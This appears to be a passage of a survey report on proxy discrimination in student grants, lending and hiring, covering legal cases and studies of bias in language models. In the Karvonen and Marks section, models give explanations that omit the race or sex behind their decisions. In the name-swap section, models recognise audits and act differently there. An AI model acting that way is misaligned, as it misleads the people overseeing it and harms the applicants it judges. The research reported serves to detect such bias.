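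|---|---|---|
| 26% | 3% | 10% |
| 57% | 19% | 17% |
| 16% | 50% | 41% |

The clusters line up well with ethnicity, but the program produced only the first two columns. It grouped students by education, age and distance, the three features DUO used to award the points, so it was almost bound to find clusters with different ratings. The third column came from the statistics office. As in the redlining theorem of 2008, someone has to supply outside information about which group a proxy stands for.

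The clusters also understate the gap. If students of every origin in a cluster had the same chance of a high rating, the table would imply a high-risk rate of about 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else, a ratio of 1.5. The audit with real group totals found a ratio of 2.0, though its comparison group included only students of Dutch origin. Holstege and colleagues fairly describe the program as a starting point for human investigators.

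Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring, to process special categories of data where "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. Lawyers were unsure how the provision fitted with the GDPR, and it did not cover other systems.

An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. It contains a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, lists the main conditions:

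- The organisation could not achieve the same result with other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records.
- Technical limits restrict any re-use of the data, and its security is state of the art.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias.

According to a Council of the EU document, the European Commission wanted the change to make it easier to test for bias while complying with data protection law. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that the European Parliament sought stricter conditions, in line with a joint opinion from the EU's data protection bodies. Both concerns are reasonable, since a list of customers by ethnicity could help a bank detect redlining but would also help someone who wanted to discriminate.

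Under the last condition, an organisation that deletes its data after a successful correction will have to collect it again to find out whether the correction lasted. Amsterdam's experience suggests that this is a difficulty, because the city appeared to have corrected the bias and the pilot then showed a new one. The condition also makes Article 4a a poor fit for the repairs that did best in Cruz and Hardt's comparison, since applying separate cut-offs requires knowing each person's group at every decision.

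Article 4a also allows testing without requiring it. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit were due to start in August 2026, but the same amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Act mainly covers software that infers how to produce its outputs, so it may not cover a points system written by officials, like DUO's. Ordinary discrimination law still applies to such a system, as the Dutch court showed.

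### Earnest and college default rates

In the United States, the clearest recent case about a proxy in lending was settled on 10 July 2025, when the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the allegations, which Earnest denied and no court ruled on.

The main proxy was the Cohort Default Rate, a government figure for how often a college's former students default on their loans. Until September 2017, Earnest included it in the score for student loan refinancing applicants, and a better score meant a lower interest rate. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different offers because other people from their colleges had repaid at different rates. This is statistical discrimination by college, and it becomes indirect discrimination by race if Black and Hispanic applicants more often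 attended colleges with high default rates. The Attorney General alleged that these applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points. The document does not quantify the difference, so readers cannot check it against a measure such as the four-fifths rule.

A college's default rate may well help predict whether a graduate will repay. The settlement does not address whether it does, or whether Earnest could have predicted repayment as well without it. In a trial, the answers could have determined whether the lender had a justification.

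The state also alleged that people at Earnest had chosen the features and weights for the refinancing score, and that underwriters could override its recommendations until 2018, with no written policy on when to do so. Earnest then allegedly designed a second model, for new student loans, at least partly to reproduce those earlier decisions. A model that copies underwriters' decisions will copy any bias in them, as happened at St George's medical school. Federal law also requires lenders to tell applicants why they were rejected. According to the state, Earnest's staff picked the reasons from a menu that at times left out some of the educational features, so an applicant whose college had lowered the score might have been given a different reason.

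Until June 2023, Earnest also automatically refused applicants who did not have at least a green card. The state alleged that this explicit rule risked discriminating by national origin.

Under the settlement, Earnest may not use college default rates or college rankings in any model. It must also test its models for discrimination every year and keep a record of the features, training data and results. The state had alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The annual testing will probably matter more than the ban, because other features could carry some of the same information as the banned ones. The settlement binds only Earnest and does not establish that other lenders break the law by using default rates.

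### Mobley v. Workday

In the most closely watched American case, Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Mobley, an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software, and received no offers. The court has not yet considered whether the software discriminates.

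In July 2024, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights (2025). Workday had argued that it was not the applicants' employer, but the court held that Mobley had adequately alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent and could therefore be liable, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true. The ruling still has wide implications, because a single supplier may screen applicants for thousands of employers, so one biased model can shut a person out of much of the job market.

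In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over whom employers had turned down through Workday's system, so that they could join the age claim. In January 2026 Workday argued that the federal law on age discrimination does not protect job applicants from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have taken that view, HR Dive reported, but the California district court hearing the case rejected it in 2017.

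On 6 March 2026 the court granted part of Workday's latest motion to dismiss and refused the rest. The employment lawyer Heather Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (2026), summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on," though some reports treated it as a major decision.

The public record of these rulings does not show which features Workday's software uses or what share of each group it rejects. A disparate-impact claim needs a comparison of whole groups, so Mobley's hundred consecutive rejections cannot fill that gap, and many applicants in a competitive field have similar records. The evidence would have to come from Workday and its customers.

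### The American dispute over disparate impact

The Workday case also shows why disparate impact matters so much for models. The court dismissed the claims that required intent. If a model never receives protected attributes, a claim based on effects is often the only way to challenge its use of a proxy for them.

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid using the theory of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In the executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, he argued that the theory presumes discrimination wherever groups have different results, even if everyone had an equal opportunity. He also argued that it pushes employers to consider race and balance the racial makeup of their workforce to avoid being sued, which he described as itself discriminatory and unconstitutional.

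The agencies have since followed the order. The EEOC had cited its guidance on AI in hiring when it backed Mobley against a motion to dismiss earlier in the Workday case. It later deleted that guidance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed the ban on practices with discriminatory effects from its rules for organisations it funds. Its June 2026 opinion that the four-fifths guidelines were unlawful went further, because employers had used them as a practical standard since 1978.

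Defenders of the theory rely on the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more black than white applicants, and the company had not shown that they were related to the work. The court held that the law forbids practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", whatever the employer intended. The pensioners' organisation AARP has backed the theory in the Workday case (Law360, *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit*).

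The order overstates the presumption, since an employer can still defend a test by validating it. But adjusting the numbers may be cheaper than validation, so the worry about informal quotas has some basis. The literature on repairs shows how easily a model can meet a target for equal rates by selecting the wrong people, as when Lipton and colleagues' classifier favored long hair. Abandoning the theory would remove the temptation to do this, but it would also remove most of the legal risk from using a feature like DUO's distance from the parents' home, which hardly predicted anything and disproportionately affected one group.

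An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the main federal employment law in 1991. Private plaintiffs can still sue under that law, as Mobley is doing. States also have their own laws. Massachusetts brought its case against Earnest under the state's general consumer protection act and the federal law on credit discrimination. *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company*, a commentary by the law firm Frost Brown Todd, describes the settlement as one of a series of state actions that followed the decline in federal enforcement. New York City has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Since January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups.

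These laws leave gaps that a federal agency could have filled. An agency can demand a company's records before it knows whether anything is wrong, whereas a rejected applicant first has to persuade a court to let the case go ahead. Mobley sued in 2023 and did not get past that stage until July 2024.

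## Language models that infer group membership from text

Illinois could bar employers from using postcodes as a proxy, and Massachusetts could stop Earnest from using college default rates, because each is a separate column in a table. A large language model, a program trained to predict the next word of a text, can take a whole résumé as input. Even if an employer deletes the name and stated sex, the model may infer a protected attribute from the applicant's dialect, college, address and clubs. As with a table, how much bias remains depends on how well the other features reveal the group.

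Text is harder to inspect than a table. Auditors could examine the three features in DUO's points system one by one, but any word or phrase in a résumé can act as a proxy. A language model can also bring in biased associations that appear in no employer's records, because it learns mainly from general text, much of it from the web, whereas Amazon's program learned from CVs sent to one company. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and avoid offensive answers. This stage, called alignment or post-training, can suppress openly prejudiced statements while leaving the underlying associations in place.

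### Dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested whether language models judge people by dialect alone. They paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standard American English, so that "I be so happy" became "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to different adjectives. If, for example, "lazy" has a probability of 0.2% after the African American English version and 0.1% after the standard one, the model associates the dialect with laziness, although the prompt never mentions race. They also used unpaired tweets, because people who speak different dialects may write about different things.

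Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When a prompt named African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For speakers of African American English, they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models' associations with the dialect most closely matched stereotypes that Americans had reported in a 1933 study. After further tests on Appalachian English and on texts with errors, the researchers concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

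The models also associated African American English with less prestigious jobs, such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist. In mock trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English, according to the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024). When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. No court would decide a case from one tweet, so we can learn little about real trials from the sizes of these gaps. But the paired tweets had the same meaning, so the gaps are good evidence that dialect itself affected the judgements.

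Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which developers had trained further on people's ratings of its answers, to see what human feedback had changed. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the adjectives the models linked to African Americans rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the group was named, while those linked to African American English barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models likewise showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice against the dialect. Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that developers recognise and filter out open racism but have no comparable safeguard against prejudice about dialect.

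Later studies suggest other causes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites estimates that African American English makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. It also cites evidence that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often rate text in the dialect lower.

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found more bias when a model compared tweets in the two dialects side by side than when it judged them separately. Extra training to treat the two versions alike reduced the average gap when the model judged tweets separately, but helped inconsistently when it compared them directly. Labelling the dialects made the bias worse, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models behave well whenever a prompt makes group membership explicit. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and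 Orji (2026) extended the method to housing and to two Nigerian varieties of English, and found bias related to both race and the prestige of the variety.

### What an anonymised résumé reveals

A formal résumé contains clues to the applicant's group, even though few people write one the way they write tweets. For *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues created 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups, making 4,000 variants without changing the qualifications. They then had models guess each applicant's group. The table gives Gemini 3 Flash's F1 scores, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect.

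| Personal details in the résumé | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | 0.97–0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.97–0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.97–0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

A single line about languages revealed ethnicity. Gender became clear gradually, through several weaker clues, much as neighbourhood and supermarket together revealed more about the invented bank's applicants than either did alone.

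The 18 models also differed in how often they chose each variant over the same résumé without personal details. On average, the most successful group's win rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than the least successful group's. Chinese men usually came first, white men also did well, and Indian and Malay applicants tended to come last. Requiring the model to explain its choice raised the average gap slightly, to 7.2 points.

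Some of the stereotyped details that Tan and colleagues deliberately used, such as membership of a robotics club, could be relevant to a job. They partly addressed this problem by testing résumés that differed only in the stated language. The version that suggested a Chinese applicant won most often in all four models, although none of the job descriptions required a particular language. An employer in Singapore might still find Mandarin useful, so the result is better evidence that anonymising a résumé fails to hide ethnicity than that every preference was unjustified.

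A language model that writes an applicant's résumé may add further proxies for group membership. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender was still easy to infer from German résumés written by language models after names and gendered word forms were removed. For the Qwen models, the words that revealed gender included "Sport" and "ergebnisorientiert" (results-oriented). Ethnicity was much harder to infer.

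### Changing only the name

Most hiring tests of language models are twin tests in which a name signals race or sex. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran one on 14 models using about 6,000 real American job advertisements. For race, each model made a yes-or-no decision on both members of each of 24,024 pairs. The figures below are percentage-point differences in the rate of phone interview invitations for five of the models.

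| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white and male names. Its racial gap was larger than the 1.6 points a field experiment had found among big American employers. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and most favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points in Llama-3.1-8B. Most of the later models also favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. The evidence that the bias changed direction after 2023 is weaker than it looks, because only one of the models tested was from that year.

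Other tests have found effects in the same direction. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, together gave slightly higher scores to Japanese résumés with female names. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had one language model suggest features that might affect decisions, then tested those features by altering the applications given to seven other models. The effects of race and sex that the models left out of their stated reasoning favoured Black applicants and women by about 3 to 5 points. The researchers also found proxies they had not specified in advance, such as fluency in Spanish and the formality of an applicant's writing.

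### Realistic prompts and college affiliation

Early studies found that a sentence in the prompt warning against discrimination removed such gaps. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed this with simple prompts, then added details an employer might include, such as the company's name and culture. With information about Meta in the prompt, Mistral Small 24B's gap in favour of Black applicants rose from 2 to 11 percentage points, despite the same warnings. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o developed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer yes or no.

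Having the models give reasons before answering removed the gap under the Meta prompt, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Every significant gap favoured Black applicants over white ones, or women over men. An employer who tested a simple prompt and then added a paragraph about the company could introduce a bias that was absent from the test.

Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and none of the model's explanations mentioned either. In one case, it described 20 years of military IT experience as a strength for a Black woman but rejected a white man with the same record on the stated grounds that his background seemed outdated. Arcuschin and colleagues found that models sometimes cited race or sex, so a monitor that reads explanations would catch only some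 cases.

Karvonen and Marks also removed names from résumés and signalled race only through college. Each résumé listed membership of an alumni technology network at either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. Open models favoured the Howard and Morehouse applicants, even though the prompts warned against bias. The gaps reached 7.6 points across this test and another with a selective employer.

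A college also indicates prestige and location, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race. Karvonen and Marks got better evidence by interfering with the models' internal representation of race.

### Removing race and sex from a model's internal activity

Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks ran invented decision prompts about Black and white people through each model and averaged the activations for each group. They then took the difference between the two averages and adjusted it for how much each number normally varies, which gave a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to race. They found a direction for sex in the same way.

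They then changed every activation v as the model processed a résumé:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u.

Here u is the direction, a unit vector, and v·u is the activation's position along it. The target b is halfway between the two groups' average positions. If those averages are 2 and 6, b is 4, and activations at 3 and 5.5 both move to 4. The edit doesn't change the activation in directions at right angles to u. Its aim is similar to that of the fair representations of 2013, but it works on a trained model without retraining it.

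The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in all four open models, and usually to below 1. It also worked in the college test, even though the race directions came from separate prompts that stated race or signalled it through a person's name. This suggests that the models had treated a line about Howard or Morehouse partly as information about race, because removing the race directions should have made little difference if they had responded only to prestige.

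On a general knowledge test, the edit lowered Mistral's score by 0.1 points and Gemma-3 12B's by 3.7. It also changed the models' acceptance rates. In the realistic setting, Gemma-3 12B's rose from 53.5% to 67.0%, which Karvonen and Marks attribute mainly to the correction of bias. That correction can't explain the whole 13.5-point rise, because even if the gaps for race and sex had both been 12 points, moving every group to a single rate between those of the worst-treated and best-treated groups would have changed the average by at most 12 points. The edit must also have made the model more lenient in general, which matters to an employer with a fixed number of interviews.

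The method requires access to a model's internal activity, so an employer who rents a closed model over the internet would have to rely on the developer to apply it. Karvonen and Marks tested only two racial groups and two sexes, and a direction found for one attribute does not protect against bias related to another, such as disability.

### Why some models favour women and Black applicants

Many language models don't favour white men, as we would expect if they simply copied historical prejudice. The most direct evidence on why comes from *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026), which had 29 models choose between pairs of candidates for 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's race, sex and disability status, so the study tested how models use this information, not whether they can infer it.

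Ten of the comparisons matched a model that had completed post-training with the version that had learned only from general text. The changes that Wang and colleagues report imply these effects on the odds of selection:

| Candidate | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Woman rather than man | +2.6% | +13.5% |
| Black rather than white | +1.9% | +10.0% |
| Disabled rather than non-disabled | −3.4% | −8.4% |

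Post-training multiplied the advantages for women and Black candidates by about 5 and the penalty for disability by 2.5. It also multiplied the weight of education, experience and skills by between 3.4 and 4.5, since before post-training qualifications had almost no effect on the models' choices either. Compared with qualifications, race and sex became somewhat more important and disability less so. Much of the amplification may simply reflect models learning to make consistent choices.

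Wang and colleagues suggest that disability fares worse because developers' training examples cover it less. In the safety examples for Olmo-3, a model with public training data, messages supporting the equal standing of disabled people were 34% less common than similar messages about gender and 40% less common than those about race. This fits the results, but a comparison of three groups is weak evidence of a cause. Retraining the model with more such messages about disability would be a better test.

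A model that favours women may be exaggerating a recent human tendency, since employers in the field experiments that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark responded slightly more often to women than to men. Human behaviour does not explain the pattern for race, because employers gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses. Karvonen and Marks removed Meta's language about diversity to test whether it was responsible, but the gaps stayed about the same size.

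Post-training could also explain why these results differ from Hofmann and colleagues' findings on dialect. Developers may have taught models to respond favourably to recognisable signs of race, such as a name, without changing how the models respond to dialect. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) supports the idea that the type of signal matters. It found that different signals for the same group changed models' answers in only partly overlapping ways, and that dialect differed most from the others.

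### Pay and mortgages

An advantage in one decision may not carry over to another. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions for six racial or ethnic groups. Every model's average estimate was between 1.0% and 2.8% higher for the male versions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them.

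In their main test, Keita and colleagues varied the résumés' descriptions as well as the names and pronouns, using phrases such as "technical lead" for men and "people manager" for women. When they gave both versions the same descriptions, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for between about a third and three fifths of the gap in the main test. The rest came from the descriptions, which a salary model might treat as information about the job.

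*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found gaps against minority neighbourhoods in how four small open models assessed mortgage applications. Each model assessed 8,373 real applications from these neighbourhoods, all of which lenders had refused. It then assessed them again with the applicants' finances unchanged but the neighbourhood's figures replaced by those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar relative income.

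Llama-3.1-8B refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often in every state and for every group tested, by 12 percentage points on average. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where it refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. Of the models in Gao and colleagues' hiring test, it had favoured Black names most strongly, so a lender relying on that result would have expected the opposite bias.

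Mistral-7B approved the two versions of the applications at nearly equal rates but gave different reasons for refusing them. Among New York applications that it refused in both versions, it gave "other" as the reason for 51.3% of those with the original Hispanic neighbourhood and 7.7% of those with the white one. Applicants can't correct or dispute an unspecified problem, and an audit of approval rates alone would miss this disadvantage. The finance-trained model in the study sometimes cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history.

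Instructions against bias had inconsistent effects. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood characteristics cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

These figures probably overstate what a careful lender would see. The prompt included the percentage of minority residents, a much clearer signal than an address, and omitted credit scores, so the models had little other information to use. Agarwal and colleagues also used a different prompt format from the one the models were trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective.

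### What a name-swapping test can show

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that a name rarely signals only one attribute. A name that suggests race may also suggest age, class or nationality. Using many names reduces the influence of any one of them, but it can't separate race from class if the names for one racial group generally suggest a lower class.

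Results also depend on how the question is asked. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of the 36 comparisons they had planned in advance was significant after correction for multiple tests. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also nearly always recognised an obvious audit, and treated candidates with otherwise identical content as tied whether the detail that varied was race or a hobby. Good behaviour in such a test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

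A name can also change the outcome more often than the average gap suggests. In Gao and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers to the two members of 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. The gap of 3.01 points implies that roughly 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Some of the differences may come from features of particular names that are unrelated to race, but one applicant in each of these pairs would still have lost an interview. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) describes this as a harm without a consistent direction, which the usual tests for disparate impact can't detect.

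A name swap, like any twin test, also misses bias that enters through the rest of the application. *PopResume* (2026) addresses this with résumés that follow population statistics. It uses path-specific effects to separate gaps that arise through job-relevant qualifications from gaps that arise through proxies such as names and addresses.

These studies test models with prompts written by researchers, whereas an employer buys a product with its own instructions, ranking rules and perhaps human review, so the results cannot establish what happened to the applicants in *Mobley v. Workday*. Models also change quickly. Keita and colleagues' November 2026 paper still included GPT-3.5, whose racial bias was in the opposite direction from that of most later models in Gao and colleagues' test. An employer would therefore need to test the version it uses, with its own prompt, and repeat the test whenever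 either changes.
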